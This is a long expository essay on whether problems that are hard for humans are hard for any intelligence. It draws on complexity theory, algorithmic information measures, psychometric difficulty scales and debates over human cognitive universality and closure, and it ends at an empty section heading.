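# Are problems that are hard for people hard for any intelligence?

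## The argument and its premises

Problems can be hard for people in different ways. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes four hundred single-digit multiplications and many additions. Almost nobody can do it in their head, and a careful person with pencil and paper needs a good part of an hour and may still make a mistake. A computer needs far less than a millionth of a second. People also can't predict whether it will rain in a given town on a given afternoon two months from now, but faster arithmetic helps very little with that problem. Heninger and Johnson note in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that after about ten days, large simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from the local climate records. A forecast for a particular day two months out may be beyond any solver, where a solver is anything that works on a problem: a person, a team with its tools,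 a program or an AI system.

It is far from obvious which of these two cases an unsolved problem such as curing Alzheimer's disease resembles. According to the absolute-hardness argument, most problems that are too hard for people are like the weather. If so, even a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive work, would do little better than people on most of them.

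### The four premises

Writers have usually argued for parts of this view and left the rest implicit. Put together, it has four premises:

1. When a problem resists capable people who have time and tools, the resistance usually comes from the problem and not from the human mind.
2. Whatever comes from the problem binds every solver.
3. A far more capable system would therefore do only slightly better than people on most such problems.
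4. Slightly better results bring only a slight advantage.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1, an empirical claim about where difficulty comes from. Some difficulty comes from the problem itself. A problem may need too many steps. Finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, for instance, can take more computation than any machine will ever perform. Or the information may be missing, as with the weather, where nobody can measure present conditions finely enough. Other difficulty comes from human limits. Human working memory is small, and Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gives three to seven as the range of digits that people can repeat backwards. Human thought is also slow compared with electronics. And people may lack the concepts that would make a solution short, though that need not be permanent. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it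 over*, point out that undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. It is harder to say whether some concepts will always be beyond people.

The phrase "time and tools" also leaves unclear which tools count. Until the 1960s NASA employed people as "computers" to do its calculations, and a ten-dollar calculator, as Barak and Edelman remark, now does sums beyond any human. A defender of premise 1 can reply that long multiplication never counted as a hard problem, since anyone with a machine can do it. That is true today, but someone applying the same premise in 1900, with the tools of 1900, would have had to class computing a million digits of pi as hard in itself. The phrase can also be read too broadly. If "tools" includes AI systems of any strength, then people with tools can do whatever AI can do, and the argument succeeds by definition.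 It has content only if "tools" means things like paper, instruments and ordinary software.

Premise 2 is close to a truism. Raye states in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that the limits follow from computation, evidence, logic and physics, and so hold for both evolved and engineered minds. But premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. Gwern points out that people and AI systems may face the same growth in computational difficulty and still differ greatly in what they get done. To get from a common limit to nearly equal performance, the argument must also assume that people already work close to the limit.

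Premise 4 shifts from solving problems to the value of solutions. It fails whenever a small advantage decides a contest, as when a horse wins a race by a fraction of a second.

Gwern sets out a narrower version of the argument in eight steps, based entirely on computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It starts from the claim that most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to very demanding classes of problem, and concludes that AI systems will have only small effects in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the steps but calls each of the first five questionable or false. The four-premise version is broader, because it also counts missing information as a source of difficulty, but it too needs all its premises to be true. Suppose someone thinks premise 1 is 80 per cent likely, and premises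 3 and 4 are each 80 per cent likely given the premises before them. The chance that all three are true is then about 51 per cent. Refuting a premise would remove this reason for doubting that superintelligence must transform the world, but it would not prove that it must.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

The claim that problems that are hard for people are hard for any intelligence has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that some problems are hard for every solver, and the strong version is that most of the important problems people find hard are hard for every solver.

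Nobody in the debate disputes the weak claim. Gwern rejects the argument as a whole but grants that complexity theory shows that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. Alexander, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, agrees that in some domains there is error that no one can remove. Heninger and Johnson, whose work provides some of the best evidence for ceilings, add that many tasks surely leave ample room above human performance. The absolute-hardness argument needs the strong claim, which evidence for the weak claim does not establish.

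In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, the technologist Nathan Myhrvold starts from a fact backed by theorems, that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, and infers that people who work at that boundary need never run short of work. But if a problem is out of reach because of the computation it demands, it is out of reach for people too, so it doesn't secure work for them. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson making much the same point, that such limits plausibly apply to brains as well as to electronics and so don't show how the two differ.

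The word "most" creates a problem for the strong claim. Anyone can write endless variants of a puzzle, so a simple count of problems is meaningless. Problems should instead be weighted by how much would change if they were solved, and by that measure a few exceptions could outweigh all the rest. A reader made this point in a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, arguing that an AI system has to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage over people, so the essay would have to show that no such strategy exists.

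A problem that is hard only for people can also look the same, to someone stuck on it, as one that is hard for any intelligence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, Scott Alexander imagines a chimpanzee who feels safe from humans up a tree because it has no notion of ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. People who call a feat impossible for a superintelligence may be in the chimpanzee's position. Alexander also offers the sceptics a reply, which is that humans can at least imagine things they cannot build, such as starships, so perhaps no invention would surprise them as a helicopter would surprise the chimpanzee.

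Alexander then ran a small test in which he asked o3, OpenAI's newest model in 2025, to work out where photographs were taken. It correctly placed a slope of bare rock, with the flag of an imaginary country planted on it, near Gorak Shep in Nepal. It named the right region for a featureless plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico, and when pressed for an exact location it was off by about 110 miles. It wrongly placed a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest and a Californian dormitory room in Ohio. So some of the pictures that seemed hopeless held enough information for a viewer who knew how to use it, though the lawn picture may not have. In a separate contest on other images, o3 only narrowly beat an expert human player, which suggests that part of the surprise came from comparing the model with ordinary people instead of the best ones.

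### What superintelligence means

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarizes it as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, and lists the three forms Bostrom describes. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking is vastly better.

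Barak and Edelman restate the first two in computing terms, as clock speed and massive parallelism, but find quality poorly defined. Sotala gives quality more substance with Bostrom's comparison to other animals. These animals do not reach human abilities even when humans train them intensively, so they lack something other than time or opportunity.

The three forms help with different sources of difficulty. Speed helps where a problem needs many steps. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate how much speed physics allows. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person and finish a year of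 thought in under an hour. But if each item added to a problem doubles the work, a machine that fast could handle only thirteen more items in the same time. Numbers help where solvers can divide the work, and quality would matter most where solvers lack a necessary concept. None of the three can supply a measurement that nobody took, although a better mind might learn more from existing measurements. Sotala restates the whole question in similar terms, asking how much better than humans AI systems could become at learning, from small amounts of data, which actions will serve their goals.

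Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is incoherent. They say that intelligence does not lie on a single scale and that what matters is power over the environment, which humans have gained through technology while their biology hardly changed. Alexander replies with a half-serious paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has no single measure either, so it may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The reply seems fair for extreme cases but less useful for close ones. The absolute-hardness argument does not need a single scale, because we can consider how far a solver could outdo the best people on each problem.

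Heninger and Johnson use a stronger definition: a mind that has arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing resources, but must still obey the laws of physics. This suits their purpose because any limit on what such a mind can do also applies to every weaker mind.

### Who has argued what

The dispute is older than today's AI systems. Sotala lists Yudkowsky (2008) and Bostrom (2014) among those who thought a fast leap to superhuman ability was possible, and contrasts them with Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016), who appealed to the unpredictability of the world. Sotala takes a middle position, that the limits to prediction are real but nothing about those limits implies that humans are near them.

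Early in 2014 the novelist Ramez Naam published two guest posts on the writer Charlie Stross's blog. They argued against the version of the "singularity" in which an AI system improves itself to godlike intelligence almost at once. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam objected that most real-world problems, probably including the design of better minds, get harder much faster than they get bigger. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, disagreed but declined to call Naam wrong. He likened the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying several poorly known quantities. Myhrvold's essay also drew on complexity, and Gwern wrote the most detailed rebuttal of the argument from complexity. The argument continues in a later essay, *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, which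 holds that even superhuman intelligences will struggle with some very ordinary tasks.

Other sceptics put less emphasis on computation. Barak and Edelman, both computer scientists, accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but argue that its advantage shrinks as plans extend further into the future. Heninger and Johnson base their argument on chaos, the growth of tiny uncertainties into large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the strong claim. They propose that human performance is already close to the best possible in many areas, including forecasting and persuasion.

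The other side doesn't rely on a single argument. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human brains are nowhere near the limits set by physics. Gwern attacks the opposing argument's premises one at a time. Alexander asks why anyone would expect the ceiling on intelligence to be exactly at the human level. His earlier *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 primer loosely based on Bostrom's book, stresses how an advantage in intelligence compounds. People keep lions in zoos, for example, even though lions are bigger, stronger and faster.

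### Why the answer matters

Hopes and fears for the long-term future both depend on the strong claim. If it is true, people should expect most of the great unsolved problems to remain roughly as hard for advanced AI as they are now, and should worry less about a system that nobody can outwit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI systems will be far easier to control if they are not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. Barak and Edelman likewise think that the prevention and deterrence societies use against human wrongdoers might work against AI systems. If the strong claim is false, a better problem-solver may find cures and technologies that now look remote, and safeguards that rely on people and machines being roughly equal in ability may fail.

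The absolute-hardness argument does not settle how much or how fast AI will change society. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades mainly because organizations adopt new technology slowly, and they say this would hold however fast the underlying methods improved. Their forecast could be right even if the argument is wrong. The argument also doesn't rule out large social change. Gwern imagines millions or billions of human-level minds, each needing so little computing power that it could run on a phone, and doubts that society could stay much the same around them, even if none of them could solve a problem that people cannot.

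## Difficulty relative to a solver and absolute difficulty

Checking premise 1 of the absolute-hardness argument requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on human performance, as everyday measures do. A teacher calls an exam question hard when few pupils get it right. Mathematicians call a conjecture hard when good mathematicians have tried and failed to prove it. Both are describing relative difficulty, which is how hard a problem is for a given population of solvers, measured by how often or how fast they solve it. Absolute difficulty is the amount of resources, such as steps, memory or data, that any solver would need.

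### Difficulty for a population

Psychologists have an exact theory of relative difficulty, item response theory, which they use to design and score tests. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every test-taker one number for ability and every question one number for difficulty, and links them by a formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P(correct) is the chance that this person answers this question correctly, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the chance is one half. A person whose ability is 2 units above the question's difficulty succeeds about 88 per cent of the time, and a person 2 units below it succeeds about 12 per cent of the time.

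Testers cannot observe ability or difficulty directly, so they give many questions to many people and find the values that best fit the results. The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. The testers therefore also have to choose a zero point, for example by setting the group's average ability to zero. A difficulty of 2 then means that the question is hard for this group. If the testers gave the same question to a group of university professors and set that group's average to zero, its difficulty might be −1.

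That kind of shift does little harm, since the questions keep their order. Solvers who find different questions hard cause a more serious problem. For example, a test might contain a twenty-digit multiplication and a short story in which the test-taker must work out who is lying. People do far better on the story, while a pocket calculator with a long enough display always gets the multiplication right but cannot attempt the story. No single pair of difficulty values fits both people and calculators, and the values for one group don't predict the results of the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) notes that such methods usually work well for people because human samples stay much the same over time. With AI systems, the results change whenever a new set of models joins the pool.

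IQ tests show that a question's difficulty for people can mean little for another kind of solver. A computer program of only 960 lines reached human level on IQ questions, according to *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), a review of the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo's book of the same title. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explain in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012) that the program relied on most IQ questions coming in a few formats, such as a series with a missing number. The questions sort people fairly well because people use general abilities to answer them, but they reveal almost nothing about a solver that relies on a list of formats.

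### Counting steps

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by the resources needed to solve it, without reference to test-takers. In the Preposterous Universe podcast episode *Scott Aaronson on Complexity, Computation, and Quantum Gravity*, Aaronson explains that computational complexity concerns these resources, mostly time and memory, and in particular how they grow with the size of the problem. The school method of multiplication takes about n² single-digit multiplications for two n-digit numbers, so going from 20 digits to 40 raises the count from about 400 to 1,600. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ attempts, so going from 20 choices to 40 raises the count from about a million to about a trillion.

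Theorists make such counts exact by fixing a standard machine, usually the Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. The choice of machine matters little because any ordinary computer can imitate any other with a modest loss of speed. A method that takes n² steps on one machine might take n⁴ on another, but changing machines will not turn 2ⁿ steps into n². Quantum computers are the main suspected exception. For a few problems, such as splitting large numbers into their prime factors, they would need far fewer steps than any known method for ordinary machines. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that these differences in growth matter for philosophy too, against the view that efficiency is a practical detail once we know a computer can solve a problem.

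This kind of difficulty doesn't depend on anyone's psychology, but it applies to families of problems, such as all multiplications or all route-planning problems. That weakens the argument for absolute hardness, because most of the problems people care about are single ones. For example, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is trivial to compute as a yes-or-no question. One program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them gives the correct answer almost at once. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, makes the same point with division. If a task consists only of 6/3, or only of 1252/626, the best program for it just prints 2, so the length of the numbers makes no difference.

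The hard part of such a question is finding a proof. Theorists can generalize this to the problem of finding a proof of at most n symbols for any given statement. A computer can check a proposed proof quickly, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method that works in all cases. The proof of one particular statement may or may not be hard to find, because a hard problem can have easy cases, just as multiplying a long number by zero is easier than multiplying two long numbers.

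### Measures for a single problem

Algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a program can produce a given result, offers measures that apply to single cases. The most famous is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string on some fixed universal computer. A million digits of pi have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program computes them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

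Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of difficulty because it ignores running time. A program can run a proof checker on every string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and print the first one that proves a given theorem. This program is only a little longer than the checker and the theorem combined. Every provable theorem with a short statement therefore has a proof of low Kolmogorov complexity, even if the program would take longer than the age of the universe to print it.

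In the 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a measure of a string's complexity, now called Kt, that counts running time as well as program length. Each program that prints the string gets a score, which is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. Kt is the lowest score. The logarithm makes one more bit of length count the same as doubling the running time. Either change doubles the work for a solver that has to guess the program, since one more bit doubles the number of candidates.

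Levin also described universal search, a method that carries out this guessing in phases. Phase i runs every program of at most i bits and gives a program of length L exactly 2^(i−L) steps, so that short programs get the most time. The search checks each output and stops at the first correct one. Suppose the best program for a puzzle is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, or 2¹⁰, to run and check. Its Kt is 20 + 10 = 30, and in phase 30 it gets 2^(30−20) steps, which is just enough. The whole search takes about 2^L times the program's running time, here 2²⁰ × 2¹⁰, or roughly a billion steps. Hernández-Orallo cites an exact bound of twice that. Theorists encode programs so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps phase i below 2^i steps in total, so all the phases up to 30 together take less than 2³¹ steps.

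At a billion steps a second, the search takes a second or two. If the program were 40 bits long with the same running time, the search would take about 13 days, and at 60 bits it would take about 37,000 years. Even a 60-bit program is tiny, shorter than eight characters of ordinary text.

Blind search therefore takes far too long for almost any interesting problem, and real solvers succeed because they already know something useful. Suppose 40 bits of the 60-bit program are a routine for sorting lists, and the solver already has such a routine. It then has to find only the other 20 bits, plus a few to call the routine, which takes a few seconds or minutes instead of 37,000 years. The formal measure is conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string when given some background information. This information may make the complexity much lower. The lecture notes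 *Kolmogorov Complexity*, on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, state that it never raises the complexity by more than a constant, since a program can ignore it.

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) quantifies how much past data can speed up a solver. For tasks with checkable solutions, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the data and the solution share, which is roughly the number of bits by which the data shorten a description of the solution. Forty shared bits can make a search about a trillion times faster. Undergraduates who learn quantum mechanics in a year have this kind of advantage over the physicists who discovered it, because their textbooks contain most of the information that the physicists had to search for.

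### The invariance theorem and its constant

All these measures refer to some fixed universal computer, and one may ask whether a different computer would give different answers. The invariance theorem limits the difference. The proof, as the encyclopedia article *Kolmogorov complexity* gives it, is short. Let K₁(s) be the complexity of a string s in one programming language and K₂(s) its complexity in another. Write an interpreter in the first language, that is, a program that runs programs of the second, and let its length be c bits. The interpreter together with the shortest program for s in the second language makes a program for s in the first. So

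K₁(s) ≤ K₂(s) + c

The constant c is the length of the interpreter and is the same for every string. The argument also works in the other direction, with another constant.

As strings get longer, c becomes negligible, but for one problem with one solution it may be larger than everything else in the formula. Someone could design a language in which the one-bit program "0" prints a proof of some famous conjecture. The interpreter for that language would be long, since it would contain the proof, but the theorem permits that. Ruling out contrived languages helps only partly, because an interpreter for an uncontrived language may still take thousands of bits. In a search, every extra bit doubles the work, so 100 extra bits multiply it by about 10³⁰. Universal search has the same weakness. Theorists call it optimal because it is slower than the best program for a problem by only a constant factor,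 but if the best program is 1,000 bits long, that factor is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Different solvers resemble different languages, because a solver's evolved instincts, education or training make some ideas short to express and leave others long. By the invariance theorem, an idea's complexity for one solver differs from its complexity for another by at most a constant, but that constant can include everything that separates the two solvers. A superintelligence might differ from a person by exactly the bits that make a solution short. The theorem therefore supports the absolute-hardness argument less than it first appears to.

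The forum post *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a limit that applies to every solver but depends on the solver's own complexity. No program can tell, for every other program, whether that program will ever stop running. A given solver might manage this for all programs up to some size, but that size cannot exceed the solver's complexity by more than a small constant. Complexity alone does not make a solver capable, since random noise has the most complexity of all.

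A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that the constant also takes resources to acquire. If a solver begins with forty useful bits, they came from somewhere. Hernández-Orallo recalls Turing's distinction between intellectual, evolutionary and cultural search, all of which use resources. If the available data contain no clue to the missing bits, every solver has to do the full search for them. It is very hard to know in advance whether this is true of a given unsolved problem. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Kt is computable, but the obvious way to compute it is to run the universal search, which solves the problem in the process. Years of failed attempts don't establish a lower bound on a problem's difficulty, although a known solution gives an upper bound.

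### Absolute difficulty in tests of intelligence

Hernández-Orallo has tried to turn these ideas into tests for any person, animal or machine. Psychologists measure a question's difficulty by giving it to a group of individuals and recording their times and success rates, which the 2015 paper calls the population-based approach. Applying this approach to minds in general would require a population of all possible solvers, and nobody knows what that population should contain. *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty*, a chapter of *The Measure of All Minds* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017), instead derives a task's difficulty from the policies, or programs, that would solve it. The difficulty is the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find the simplest acceptable policy.

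"Acceptable" needs a threshold, because many tasks have no single point at which they count as solved. The difficulty of the video game Pac-Man, for example, depends on how many points the player needs. The definition also covers a whole task, with many possible instances, so that a solver cannot rely on a memorized answer. In one example from the 2015 paper, researchers had Talon, a dolphin in Florida, choose the panel with fewer dots. A solver could memorize "left" or "right" for a single pair of panels, but would need a policy to handle an endless supply of new pairs.

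Even then, the difficulty of one instance depends on the solver's policy. A solver that counts the dots will find all pairs of panels about equally easy. One that samples random points on the panels and compares how many land on dots will struggle when the dots cover nearly equal areas. Hernández-Orallo concludes that the difficulty of an instance makes sense only relative to a task, and accepts that the choice of reference machine can change it.

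The C-test, an earlier test built on these principles, asks for the next letter in a series. The series a, d, g, j continues with m and has a difficulty of 9. The series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d continues with d and has a difficulty of 14. Difficulty is measured in the units of Kt, so the five extra points mean 32 times as many steps of search. Steady gains on such a scale therefore require exponentially growing resources, according to the review of Hernández-Orallo's book. This gives the sceptics some support, although the review adds that such gains imply nothing simple about power in the world. It also reports that Hernández-Orallo himself thinks the C-test measures too narrow an ability to count as a test of intelligence.

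Checking an answer also adds to the difficulty. Universal search assumes that a solver can verify a candidate with a single test, as with a proof, but a medical treatment may help some patients and not others. Hernández-Orallo estimates that a solver would need roughly (z × σ / m)² trials to confirm that a policy's average result lies above a threshold. Here σ is the standard deviation of the results, m is the average's margin above the threshold, and z depends on how sure the solver wants to be (1.96 for 95 per cent confidence). At that confidence, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a margin of 0.05 require about 384 trials, while a margin of 0.01 requires about 9,600. A less noisy experiment would reduce the number of trials, but faster thinking would not.

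Zhou and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, have since placed questions from ordinary AI tests on scales they call absolute. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which grades a question from 0 to 5 or more on one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. The language model GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 test collections. A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Unlike a value from item response theory, this score stays the same when other AI systems join or leave the comparison. The study's conclusion, quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, lists overfitting to specific populations of AI systems among the faults of conventional evaluation.

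The scales still depend on a population of people. Zhou and colleagues looked at how many people reach each stage of education, noticed that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question of level l, and used this as a rule of thumb for all 18 scales. About one person in a thousand gets a level-4 question right. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the levels in more absolute terms, as the requirements that "a fully competent solver must satisfy". But a solver with an unexpected method may avoid some of these requirements, as the short IQ program did.

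Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, made the human anchor explicit and tested the rule of thumb that each step up a scale divides the share of people who succeed by ten. They collected human results on school and reasoning tests, and had language models estimate how the world's population would do on the same questions. A step on the scale for volume, the amount of work in a question, divided the share by about 32. A step in knowledge divided it by about 5, and a step in comprehension by about 1, so questions with a higher comprehension level were hardly any harder for people.

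Those figures are rough. When Romero and colleagues had the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, the errors averaged 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests but 12 to 16 on an international school test. On the school test, the subgroup's unadjusted results were closer to the full sample's than the predictions were. The unevenness of the scales still suggests that even careful experts with detailed rubrics misjudge how fast difficulty rises for people, so their judgements of what is hard for any possible mind deserve even less trust.

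### A working definition

A problem is hard in the absolute sense to the degree that every physically possible solver, given the same information, needs large resources to solve it. This definition keeps what is useful in the measures above.

"Every physically possible solver" includes minds very unlike human ones, as long as they obey the laws of physics. "The same information" excludes a machine that has the answer stored in it. It also means that the resources used include the search that produced a solver's useful knowledge, whether that search was evolution, schooling or the training of an AI system. When the knowledge helps with thousands of problems, only a fraction of that search counts toward each one. "Resources" include experiments as well as steps and memory. The phrase "to the degree" is needed because absolute hardness has no natural threshold. A large computer may still easily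 solve a problem that takes a thousand times more work than another.

By this definition, twenty-digit multiplication is easy, and forecasting one afternoon's weather two months ahead is extremely hard. Nobody knows how hard most unsolved problems are in this absolute sense. If even one solver succeeds with few resources, using information that everyone had, the problem was never very hard. Showing that a problem is hard requires a mathematical proof or an argument from physics that covers all solvers, including those that nobody has built.

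## Whether the human mind has limits that other minds would not share

Nobody can list every possible solver, so it is hard to show, one problem at a time, that all of them would struggle. Some writers instead argue about whether the human mind has limits that other minds would not share. If people can in principle think anything that any mind can think, the problems they fail to solve seem more likely to be hard in themselves, as premise 1 of the absolute-hardness argument says. Premise 1 looks weaker if other minds could grasp some truths that people cannot.

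### Universality

Each step of a Turing machine is so simple that a child could do it by hand. A person with the machine's table of rules, a pencil and enough paper can therefore carry out any computation that a computer can, though very slowly. The quotation website Quotewise attributes to Alan Turing the remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". If thinking is a kind of computation, then a patient enough person with notebooks could do anything that any other mind can do.

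The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that can be explained. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that all new knowledge comes from guessing explanations and criticizing the guesses. In his view, a thinking machine would have to work the same way, so it could outdo people only in speed and memory, and people could use the same technology to catch up.

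In *David Deutsch*, an episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch to defend the view that the human mind has no limits that other minds would not share. One objection is that some kinds of insight might need special circuits that human brains lack. Deutsch replied that such a circuit would still be a computer connected to the rest of the brain by ordinary signals, and that an artificial device sending the same signals would give a person the same insight.

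Patel objected that people differ a great deal. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where they may be unable to total a bank deposit slip, and it is hard to believe that they could all have invented quantum computing. Deutsch attributed such differences to software, meaning what people have learned and want to learn. An English speaker who never learns Mandarin has nothing wrong with their brain. Patel answered that identical twins adopted into different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond to some unnoticed shared trait. That is possible, but a difference in how easily people learn seems a simpler explanation. Deutsch could accept that explanation and still say that everyone can understand everything given enough time, although it might take some people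 longer than a lifetime.

In online discussions, people who think the human brain is universal sometimes add an argument about brute force, which means trying possibilities one by one with no idea which are promising. If civilization worked on a problem for thousands of years and never found a better method, they argue, there probably isn't one, and a superintelligence would have to use brute force too. It might do in a day what takes people centuries, but on this view it would differ from people much less than people differ from chimpanzees, who would never build a rocket however long they had.

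Thousands of years of failure to solve a problem would be decent evidence that it is hard for any intelligence, but civilizations do miss things. For millennia, people multiplied n-digit numbers by methods that, like the one taught in school, took about n² steps. In 1960 the mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba found a method that takes only about n^1.58 steps and uses nothing beyond school algebra. Because a person found it, the case doesn't show that human minds are incapable of finding certain solutions. It does show that people can go a very long time without finding a better method even when one exists. Most of today's open problems have had only decades of serious work.

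### What universality leaves out

Universality sets no limit on how long a computation takes. In an hour, a computer that performs a billion steps a second does work that would take a person about 114,000 years at one step a second, without sleep or mistakes. Deutsch accepts this general point and told Patel that people could not solve many route-planning problems within the age of the universe. He claims only that human minds differ from other minds in nothing but speed and memory, though those differences can still determine whether anyone ever solves a problem.

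Deutsch expects technology to remove the difference. It may one day, but for now a person using a fast computer still has to read the output at human speed. Removing the difference would not support premise 1 either. If implants made people think ten thousand times faster and they then solved problems that no one can solve now, those problems would turn out to have been hard only for unaided minds.

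The other gap in the argument concerns understanding. Gwern imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to fill them. The ant could perhaps come to understand human civilization, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant, and it's unclear how the ant would have learned to use them. A participant in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes a similar point about children in kindergarten. They could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false that computers run on, and so could carry out any operation in it. But they would have no idea what the operations were for, and couldn't work them out again after forgetting them.

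A universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no person has. If a concept has too many parts for anyone to keep in mind at once, the limit on memory becomes in practice a limit on what people can think. Deutsch would say that tools can extend memory, and they often do. A good notation packs many parts into one symbol, which lets students handle equations that would fill a page if written in words. But nobody has shown that every useful concept can be packed this way.

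Deutsch also told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could rewrite its connections in enough detail. If so, people differ from apes mostly in the program their brains run. A critic can then ask why there couldn't be a still better program. Deutsch answers that the ability to create explanations is the last step, because no ability goes further than being able to explain everything. But only one species has ever taken that step, so it is hard to tell whether another could follow.

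Even if Deutsch is completely right, his view adds little support to the absolute-hardness argument. It rules out the possibility that people might fail where machines succeed because no human could ever grasp a particular concept. But people could still fail because they think slowly, have small memories, or need an explanation that nobody has thought of yet.

### Cognitive closure

The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1970s that human minds have built-in limits. He divides open questions into problems, which people are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls it a truism of biology that such limits exist. The genes that make a human embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects mental abilities to come with limits in the same way. Rats never learn to run a maze whose solution depends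 on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept.

On this view, a mystery is always a mystery for a particular species. Chomsky allows that a differently structured intelligence might find human mysteries simple and wonder why people can't solve them. The view implies that some problems are hard for people because of how people are built, which conflicts directly with premise 1.

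Chomsky also replies to Deutsch, who holds that the search for better explanations has no end. A search can be endless and still leave things out, just as there are infinitely many English sentences and none of them is Greek. The comparison doesn't work against Turing's kind of universality, because a universal computer can run every program, including one that produces Greek. It is stronger against Deutsch's claim about explanations, because a community could keep inventing new theories forever and never find the one it needed.

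Chomsky names few definite mysteries, but the philosopher Colin McGinn argues for one in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never give it a grasp of that property. He argues that human minds are closed to P, his name for whatever it is about the brain that makes it conscious. McGinn thinks that P must exist, because the alternative is a miracle, and that the true theory of it is as natural and prosaic as the theory of how the liver produces bile. He then considers the two ways people might find it.

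Introspection shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. It also gives them concepts only of their own kinds of experience. A general theory of how experience depends on the brain would have to cover other kinds too, such as what bats experience when they sense the world by echo, so it would contain concepts that people cannot form.

They could also study the brain from outside. People perceive things as laid out in space, and McGinn cannot imagine any spatial feature of the brain that would make consciousness intelligible. Scientists can infer things they don't see, such as molecules, but only to explain what they observe, and nothing they observe in a brain requires them to mention consciousness. McGinn concludes that neither approach can reveal P.

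McGinn leaves open whether another kind of mind could solve the mind-body problem. He distinguishes relative closure, where some possible minds could solve it, from absolute closure, where none could, and he would not be surprised if the closure were absolute. But a mind that formed all its concepts as people form mathematical ones, without relying on the senses or introspection, might solve the problem easily. He also says that a large increase in general intelligence would not help a mind that formed its concepts in the human way. So if he is right, a superintelligence could solve the problem only if it formed concepts differently from people.

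### Objections to closure

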